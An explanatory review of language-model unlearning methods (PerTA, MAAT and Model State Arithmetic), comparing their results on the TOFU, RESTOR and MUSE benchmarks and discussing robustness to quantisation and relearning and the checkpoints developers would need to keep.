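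The test with random coefficients is harder to interpret. Cai and colleagues describe drawing them uniformly between 0 and 1, and their results were very unstable. On the 1% task, the extraction strength on the forget set was 0.292 with a standard deviation of 0.296. If each of a billion weights had its own random coefficient, the differences should average out and every run should give much the same model. The wide spread suggests each run used one random number for the whole vector, or for large parts of it. A better control would shuffle PerTA's own coefficients among the weights. If the shuffled version did worse, that would show that the gradients identify the right weights, and not just a good overall strength.

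Like λ, the exponent in the formula trades forgetting against retention. PerTA-grad uses the first power of the gradients and PerTA-fisher the second. With the eighth power, extraction strength on the retained authors rose to 0.493 on the 10% task, but forget quality fell to −9.796. The theory from the coloured digits would predict this trade-off when forgotten and retained knowledge depend on many of the same weights.

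### Computing time

On the 10% task with the 1B model, PerTA-grad took 6.9 minutes on one GPU. Fine-tuning the copy took 4.8 minutes, computing the coefficients took 2.0 minutes, and the subtraction took about a hundredth of a second. NPO with a retain loss took 23.0 minutes, and gradient difference took 7.3.

PerTA's advantage over NPO grows with the size of the request, but its advantage over gradient difference shrinks. On the 1% task, PerTA-grad took 2.4 minutes and gradient difference took 3.5. Computing the coefficients takes about two minutes for any request, because the gradients are computed over the forget and retain sets, which together always make up the whole dataset. Using a fifth of the examples reduces this to under half a minute and gives similar results. Unlike plain negation, PerTA still needs some retained data.

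### Negating part of an adapter

*MAAT* (Yagnik, Gaur and colleagues, 2026) chooses what to subtract in larger units. Its models learn the facts through low-rank adapters, and the units are the adapters' dimensions, each made up of one column of B and the matching row of A. The method scores the dimensions by the size of the forget-set gradient and subtracts only from the top half. Before subtracting, it runs gradient ascent, removing any part of the update that conflicts with the retain gradient. It also deletes some high-scoring dimensions outright. After the subtraction, it trains the adapter on the retain set to repair the damage.

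Another language model judged Llama-3.2-3B's answers on TOFU's 5% task. Negating the full adapter made Llama forget every target answer, but only 0.2% of the answers it was meant to keep were still correct. With MAAT, it forgot 67.5% of the target answers, and 46.6% of those it was meant to keep were still correct.

This is a poor comparison with plain negation. The adapter was trained on both sets, so by the paper's formula, subtracting all of it at strength 1 leaves an adapter of zero and restores the base model, which never learned about any of the authors. In plain negation, Cai and colleagues subtract a vector trained only on the forget set. A more informative baseline is further training on the retain set with no unlearning step, after which the model forgot 67.0% and retained 45.1%, almost the same as with MAAT.

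An ablation on another set of questions gives better evidence for the selective subtraction. Adding it, together with a related penalty in the repair training, raised the share of facts forgotten from 43% to 71% and lowered the share retained from 90% to 76%. These figures are approximate because each group had only 100 questions.

### Whether the knowledge can come back

Developers often quantise a finished model, storing each weight with fewer bits to save memory. This rounds the weights, which can erase a small edit. If the allowed values are 0.05 apart, an original weight of 0.50 and an edited weight of 0.485 both become 0.50. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) describes quantisation as a simpler and more effective way to recover forgotten knowledge than jailbreaks and similar attacks.

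Cai and colleagues quantised their edited 1B models. For PerTA-grad, average forget quality fell from −0.686 to −1.340, and extraction strength rose from 0.072 to 0.095 on the forget set and from 0.376 to 0.421 on the retain set. All three changes would fit with rounding having undone a small part of the edit. Extraction strength on the forget set was 0.726 before unlearning, so most of the forgetting survived.

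The test doesn't show that PerTA resists quantisation better than other methods, because the scores for the other methods come from unquantised models. Plain negation is missing from the comparison. Cai and colleagues also don't say how many bits they used. According to *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026), 8-bit models behave much like unquantised ones, while 4-bit quantisation is a much harder test.

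Even if unlearning survives quantisation, brief further training can bring the knowledge back, which is called relearning. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), gradient ascent reduced a six-billion-parameter model's score on the forgotten material from 78.9 to almost nothing. The score was zero after quantisation but returned to 78.2 after relearning. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) shows that unlearned models tend to recover the forgotten text even when fine-tuned on harmless data that doesn't contain it.

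No published relearning test seems to include a negated model. A useful test would train the negated model and the retrained model on the same data and compare how fast each improves, since any model can learn answers it sees. The nearest evidence comes from Dou and colleagues, who removed books one after another and found that scores on a removed book sometimes rose again as the model forgot later ones.

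PerTA might do better than plain negation in such a test. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that an edit resists relearning when it concentrates on the weights most important to the forget set and avoids those important to the retain set. PerTA's coefficients are designed to produce this pattern, although they leave a weight half edited when the two gradients are equal.

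## Earlier checkpoints: computing the vector before the model knew the data

In the original MUSE test, negation left a language model reciting Harry Potter almost word for word. In Cai and colleagues' experiments, it removed the targeted material along with much of what the model should have kept. The two edits used different reference checkpoints. MUSE fine-tuned the finished model, which already knew the books, while Cai and colleagues fine-tuned a model that had never seen the forget set. Rezaei and colleagues compared these two choices directly.

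### A copy with nothing left to learn

Fine-tuning changes a model only to the extent that the model is still wrong. Take a linear model with output w · x, trained to minimise half the squared error. The gradient of its loss on the forget set is

Σ (w · x_i − y_i)x_i

where y_i is the right answer for input x_i. If the finished model gets every answer exactly right, every bracket is zero. The copy never moves, so τ = 0, and no value of λ will make the model forget anything.

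Computing the vector from an earlier checkpoint avoids this. Suppose a model with two weights starts at (0, 0) and learns to output 1 for the forget input (1, 0) and 1 for the retain input (0, 1). Its final weights are (1, 1). A copy of the starting model trained on the forget input alone ends at (1, 0), so the task vector τ is (1, 0). Subtracting τ from the final weights gives (0, 1), the same weights that training on the retain input alone would have produced.

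A language model's loss never quite reaches zero, so its vector doesn't vanish completely. Adam-type optimisers rescale the gradient, so even a very small gradient can move the weights a normal distance. The vector could then be fairly long and consist mostly of noise.

In a related explanation, Rezaei and colleagues hypothesize that a vector from the finished model mixes the influence of the forget set with the model's other knowledge, which makes it a noisy and biased estimate of that influence. Their experiments compare the behaviour of edited models, not the vectors themselves, so they can show that an earlier checkpoint helps but provide only indirect evidence about why.

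### Model State Arithmetic

Their method, Model State Arithmetic (MSA), appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026. The full formula is

θ_new = θ_full − λ(θ_f − θ_0) + β(θ_r − θ_0)

Here θ_0 is a checkpoint from before the model saw the forget set. Fine-tuning it on the forget set gives θ_f, and fine-tuning it on a sample of the retain set gives θ_r. The last term is the retain vector, with its own coefficient β. Without that term, the formula matches the plain baseline of Cai and colleagues.

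The two-weight model can illustrate the effect of the retain vector. If the retain input changes to (0.6, 0.8) and its right answer is still 1, the final weights become (1, 0.5) and τ stays at (1, 0). Subtracting τ leaves (0, 0.5), and the output on the retain input drops from 1 to 0.4. Training the starting model on the retain input alone gives a retain vector of (0.6, 0.8). Adding 0.6 times this vector changes the weights to (0.36, 0.98), which brings the retain output back to 1 but makes the forget output 0.36.

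The result still differs from the retrained model, which would have weights of (0.6, 0.8) and a forget output of 0.6. The two vectors sum to (1.6, 0.8), but training on both inputs together moved the weights by (1, 0.5). Tang and colleagues define the retain-set part of training as whatever remains after their subtraction, so they don't have to assume that such vectors add up.

Whether MSA used a retain vector depends on the benchmark:

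- On TOFU, the published searches for the Llama models always included one, because none of the values they tried for β was zero.
- On RESTOR, MSA never used one.
- On the Books collection of MUSE, the search could set β to zero, and the paper doesn't report which value it chose.

The main baseline is the ordinary vector, which comes from fine-tuning the finished model. On TOFU, the baseline also included a retain vector computed from the finished model, which already knew the retained authors. The TOFU comparison therefore tests a better forget vector and a better retain vector at the same time.

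### Removing twenty invented authors

For the main TOFU test, Rezaei and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on all 200 invented authors and then removed 20 of them. They repeated the test with OLMo-2-7B.

GPT-4o compared each answer with the true answer, the retrained model's answer and several wrong ones, and picked the closest. The forgetting score is the share of questions about removed authors for which GPT-4o did not pick the true answer. The matching score is the share for which it picked the retrained model's answer. For retained authors, either the true answer or the retrained model's answer counts as correct. GPT-4o made the same choice as a human in 96% of 200 checked judgements.

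An edited model can give the same answer as the retrained model even about fictional people, because both draw on what they learned from other data. One question asks for the name of an author born in Tel Aviv on a specific date in 1930. The fictional author is named Moshe Ben-David, but the retrained model and the MSA model both answered Yehuda Amichai, a real poet.

The MSA row uses the checkpoint immediately before the TOFU training. For Llama, this is the instruct model.

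| Model | Llama: forgetting | Llama: matching | Llama: retention | OLMo: forgetting | OLMo: matching | OLMo: retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.03 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.94 |
| Retrained | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| MSA | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.82 |
| Ordinary vector | 0.80 | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.82 |
| NPO | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.30 | 0.76 |
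| RMU | 0.86 | 0.12 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.94 |

The ordinary vector failed in different ways on the two models. On Llama, it removed about as much as MSA but also lost nearly half of the answers the model was meant to keep. On OLMo, it preserved as many of those answers as MSA but left nearly half of the unwanted ones. The vector's direction seems poor, so a larger λ does too much damage and a smaller one removes too little. However, the paper reports only the best setting for each model, so it doesn't show the whole trade-off.

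RMU had the best forgetting and retention scores on both models. Its matching score was low because it often refuses to answer questions about the removed authors. Rezaei and colleagues point out that a refusal can reveal that someone was in the forget set. A developer who only wants to remove the facts might prefer RMU. MSA does better when the goal is to behave like the retrained model, although it matched that model on fewer than half of the questions.

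MSA's advantage over the ordinary vector grows with the number of authors removed. On Llama-3.2-1B, the ordinary vector did about as well as MSA at removing two authors. It even had a slightly higher matching score, 0.40 compared with 0.35, but that is a difference of two answers out of 40. With ten authors removed, the ordinary vector's retention score was 0.79, compared with 0.88 for MSA. With twenty removed, the scores were 0.46 and 0.85.

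TOFU's own forget-quality measure would have ranked the methods differently on the 20-author task. The ordinary vector scored 0.86 and MSA 0.28, where 1 means no detectable difference from the retrained model. The measure covers only the removed authors, so it doesn't reflect that the ordinary vector had destroyed more than half of the other answers.

An early checkpoint doesn't improve every unlearning method. Rezaei and colleagues also ran NPO, RMU and gradient difference on the instruct model before its TOFU training, then applied the resulting weight changes to the finished model. The retention score fell from 0.92 to 0.71 for NPO, from 0.97 to 0.77 for RMU and from 0.90 to 0.40 for gradient difference. This is unsurprising, since the checkpoint had never learned the facts these methods are meant to remove. Negation benefits from a model that doesn't know the facts because its first step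 is to train the model on them.

### Undoing false facts

RESTOR is a cleaner test of the reference checkpoint because MSA used no retain vector on that benchmark. Training on the benchmark's false documents had made the models worse at answering 1,051 questions about real people and things, and the edit was meant to restore the correct answers.

| Model | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
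| After training on false documents | 44.31% | 37.60% |
| Never trained on them | 64.80% | 49.76% |
| MSA, checkpoint just before the documents | 63.95% | 47.80% |
| Ordinary vector | 44.50% | 38.47% |
| NPO | 48.45% | 34.73% |
| RMU | 41.47% | 36.00% |

On Llama, MSA recovered 96% of the lost accuracy. The ordinary vector raised accuracy by 0.19 points, or about two questions. RMU and gradient difference, which are designed to remove answers, left both models less accurate than before.

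The 96% is less impressive than it looks because the false documents were the only thing the damaged model had learned since the checkpoint, so the ideal model is the checkpoint itself. MSA repeats the same training on a copy of the checkpoint and subtracts the resulting weight change from the damaged model, which should roughly undo the original training. Success wasn't guaranteed, since two training runs don't make identical changes, but a developer in this position could go back to the checkpoint instead.

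More distant checkpoints are a harder test. When the vector was computed from Llama's base model, before it was trained to follow instructions, MSA reached 59.40% and recovered 74% of the lost accuracy. On OLMo, a vector computed from a checkpoint about 3.5 trillion tokens earlier still recovered 66%. Neither edit can be explained as a return to the checkpoint, because later training had changed the weights a good deal before the edit was applied.

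### Books that a model no longer recites but still recognises

The Books test treats reciting a book and recognising it as separate signs of memory. Rezaei and colleagues' version has 29 books, four of which the model had to forget. They trained OLMo on all 29 for ten passes.

The attack score in the table is the probability that Min-K%, a membership inference attack, rates a forgotten passage as more familiar to the model than a new one. Min-K% uses the tokens in a passage to which the model assigns the lowest probability. A score near the retrained model's 0.45 is ideal. Privacy leakage is on the MUSE scale, where zero matches the retrained model.

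| Model | Verbatim recall | Attack score | Privacy leakage | Retained knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.49 | 1.00 | −100.0 | 0.62 |
| Retrained | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.67 |
| MSA | 0.16 | 0.37 | 14.7 | 0.65 |
| Ordinary vector | 0.13 | 0.92 | −84.3 | 0.48 |
| NPO | 0.15 | 1.00 | −99.9 | 0.62 |
| RMU | 0.08 | 0.55 | −17.8 | 0.64 |
| Gradient difference | 0.01 | 0.50 | −9.5 | 0.45 |

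The ordinary vector stopped the model from reciting the books, which it had not done in the original MUSE test. The starting model here recited much less, and the researchers tuned the strength of the edit. But the attack could still recognise the forgotten books 92% of the time, and the model's score on retained knowledge fell by about a quarter. NPO reduced recitation to about the same level but didn't reduce the attack's success.

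MSA came close to the retrained model on every metric. Gradient difference and RMU were about as good on privacy leakage, with small errors in the opposite direction, but gradient difference lost much more of the knowledge it was meant to keep. On Llama-3.1-8B, with the base model as the checkpoint, MSA had a privacy leakage of −1.4, compared with −46.4 for RMU, and a retained-knowledge score of 0.55, compared with 0.64 for the retrained model. The paper reports no ordinary-vector result for Llama-3.1-8B.

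### How far back the checkpoint can be

Developers don't save a checkpoint before every document, so Rezaei and colleagues also used OLMo checkpoints from much earlier in pre-training. The table's first column is the number of tokens each checkpoint was trained on. The final pre-trained model was trained on about four trillion, and the forget sets came after that.

| Tokens seen | TOFU matching | TOFU retention | RESTOR accuracy | Books: retained knowledge | Books: privacy leakage |
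|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 billion | 0.31 | 0.64 | 45.67% | 0.51 | 56.4 |
| 2,207 billion | 0.40 | 0.85 | 46.21% | 0.45 | 74.1 |
| 3,691 billion | 0.44 | 0.85 | 47.27% | 0.63 | 27.6 |
| 3,859 billion | 0.45 | 0.83 | 47.64% | 0.59 | 23.5 |
| About 4 trillion | 0.42 | 0.82 | 47.80% | 0.65 | 14.7 |

Using a checkpoint from 100 to 300 billion tokens earlier made little difference on TOFU and RESTOR, but it increased privacy leakage on Books. Going back trillions of tokens gave worse results on most measures. Results worsened least on RESTOR. According to Rezaei and colleagues, this is because the false documents produce an unusually distinctive vector.

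Subtracting a given vector has the same effect wherever the weights are in a linear model, but not in a real network, where continued pre-training gradually changes what each weight does. A vector from an old checkpoint therefore fits the finished model less well, and the effect declines with distance, as one would expect.

On Books, a very low attack score can still reveal which books were forgotten. The checkpoint at 2,207 billion tokens lowered the attack score to 0.04, which the paper marks as better than the ideal model because it treats lower scores as better. But at that score, the model almost always predicts the forgotten books less well than books it wasn't trained on, so an attacker who knows this can reverse the test and identify them 96% of the time.

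The first version of the paper, from June 2025, traced the decline further with the smaller OLMo-2-1B. The matching score was 0.48 with a checkpoint about 20 billion tokens before the end of pre-training and 0.44 with one almost three trillion tokens back. With a checkpoint that had seen only 210 billion tokens, the matching score fell to 0.24 and the forgetting score to 0.39.

#### Training after the forget set

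The distance between the forget set and the finished model matters too, not just the distance between the checkpoint and the forget set, because trillions of other tokens can follow a document in a real training run. Rezaei and colleagues tested a small version of this by training Llama-3.2-1B on TOFU and then on about 20 million tokens of web text. The web text alone raised the forgetting score from 0.05 to 0.48. MSA, with the instruct model as its checkpoint, raised it to 0.83, the same as the retrained model's score, without reducing retention.

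Twenty million tokens is tiny compared with a pre-training corpus. No test in the paper removes a document from the middle of a real pre-training run, so the evidence that old checkpoints work applies only to material learned at or near the end.

In another experiment, the model saw the authors twice, with web text in between. The table shows MSA with four different reference checkpoints.

| Reference checkpoint | Forgetting | Matching | Retention |
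|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct model, before any exposure | 0.76 | 0.38 | 0.89 |
| After the first exposure | 0.67 | 0.31 | 0.71 |
| After the first exposure and the web text | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.89 |
| After the second exposure | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.81 |

The best checkpoint was from before the model first saw the authors. The best of the other three had trained on web text since it last saw them, and so had forgotten some of what it knew about them. This supports the idea that the vector improves when the copy has more to learn, and it's better evidence than the earlier comparisons because those three checkpoints had all seen the same authors.

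### Why a similar vector did badly in the PerTA experiments

The plain baseline in the PerTA paper also starts from a model that had never seen the invented authors, yet it badly damaged the model's knowledge of the authors it was meant to retain. On the 20-author task with Llama-3.2-1B, extraction strength for the retained authors fell to 0.114, compared with 0.746 for the retrained model. Starting from an early checkpoint is therefore not enough to protect that knowledge. The two papers differ in at least four other ways.

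MSA used a retain vector in its published TOFU results and the PerTA baseline didn't, but that vector can't account for most of MSA's success on the 8B Llama model. The first version of the MSA paper also reports results without it. When removing 20 authors from that model, MSA scored 0.81 for forgetting, 0.42 for matching and 0.93 for retention without the retain vector, and 0.77, 0.43 and 0.97 with it. The ordinary vector did worse on all three even with its own retain vector, scoring 0.65, 0.34 and 0.81.

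The published MSA scores were only slightly lower for Llama-3.2-1B than for the 8B model, with retention at 0.85 instead of 0.91. In the PerTA experiments, plain negation improved only from 0.114 to 0.150 when the model grew from one to three billion parameters. Size may matter more above three billion, since PerTA itself preserved far more in an 8B model, but Cai and colleagues didn't test plain negation at that size.

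**The measure of retention.** Extraction strength requires exact wording, while GPT-4o accepts any answer with the right facts. This difference probably explains part of the gap, but not all of it. In one example from the MSA paper, a correct answer about a retained author got a ROUGE score of 0.3 because the model phrased it differently. Cai and colleagues also measured ROUGE on the retained authors and found that PerTA nearly doubled the plain vector's score on the larger tasks, so the plain score can't have been much above 0.5, whereas the 1B model without a retain vector scored 0.82 in the first MSA paper.

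Cai and colleagues trained their copy for 20 passes and Rezaei and colleagues for five, and in the runs without a retain vector both subtracted the result at λ = 1. The longer training probably gave Cai and colleagues a much longer vector. Subtracting it left the model with an extraction strength of 0.046 on the forget set, below the retrained model's 0.059, so it had removed too much. Halving the vector raised extraction strength on the retained authors from 0.114 to 0.309 and also brought the forgetting closer to the retrained model's.

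On the 1B model, the five-pass vector had the opposite problem, scoring 0.96 for retention but only 0.52 for forgetting. With a retain vector to limit the damage, Rezaei and colleagues could raise λ to 1.5, which increased forgetting to 0.69 and left retention at 0.96. For the two-author task, where five passes amount to far fewer training steps, the search yielded λ = 3.5.

Vector length is therefore the most likely main reason for the disagreement, followed by the measure of retention. The results on MUSE fit this too. Cai and colleagues used a learning rate ten times that of Rezaei and colleagues, and their model lost almost all knowledge of the retained articles, though they tested News instead of Books. Neither paper reports the length of its vectors. An experiment that varied only the number of training passes and used both measures of retention would settle most of the question.

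### What developers would have to keep

MSA needs a checkpoint from before the model first saw the forget set. Developers already save checkpoints in case training crashes, and one copy of a seven-billion-parameter model takes about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. Developers would also need a record of when each document entered training, which Rezaei and colleagues recommend keeping. A suitable checkpoint is harder to find for popular texts because the web contains many copies, and the first may appear very early in training.

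*CATA* requires the developer to keep the original finished model. Keeping an earlier checkpoint is easier to reconcile with a deletion request, because that checkpoint was never trained on the data. But the developer still needs the forget set to compute the vector and would have to delete the set afterwards.

Other methods ask developers to keep more or compute more. Rezaei and colleagues mention amnesiac unlearning, which stores the weight change from every training step that might later need undoing, an impossible amount for a large language model. *Rewind-to-Delete* (Mu and Klabjan, 2024) returns to a saved checkpoint and trains again on the retain set. This comes with a mathematical guarantee, but the cost grows with the data that remains. If no checkpoint exists, the method reconstructs one by reversing the training steps. A step of gradient descent takes the weights from θ_old to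 θ_old − η∇f(θ_old), so to reverse it, the method solves

x = θ_new + η∇f(x)

for the earlier weights x. Each reversed step needs gradients on the original training data, which would be very expensive for a large language model.

Choosing λ and β is another problem for MSA. On TOFU, Rezaei and colleagues chose them using a validation score that included how often the edited model matched the retrained one. They tuned the competing methods the same way, so the comparison is fair, but a developer who had a retrained model would not need to unlearn anything. The measures used in the RESTOR and Books searches didn't require a retrained model, and the RESTOR search needed only a set of questions with known answers.
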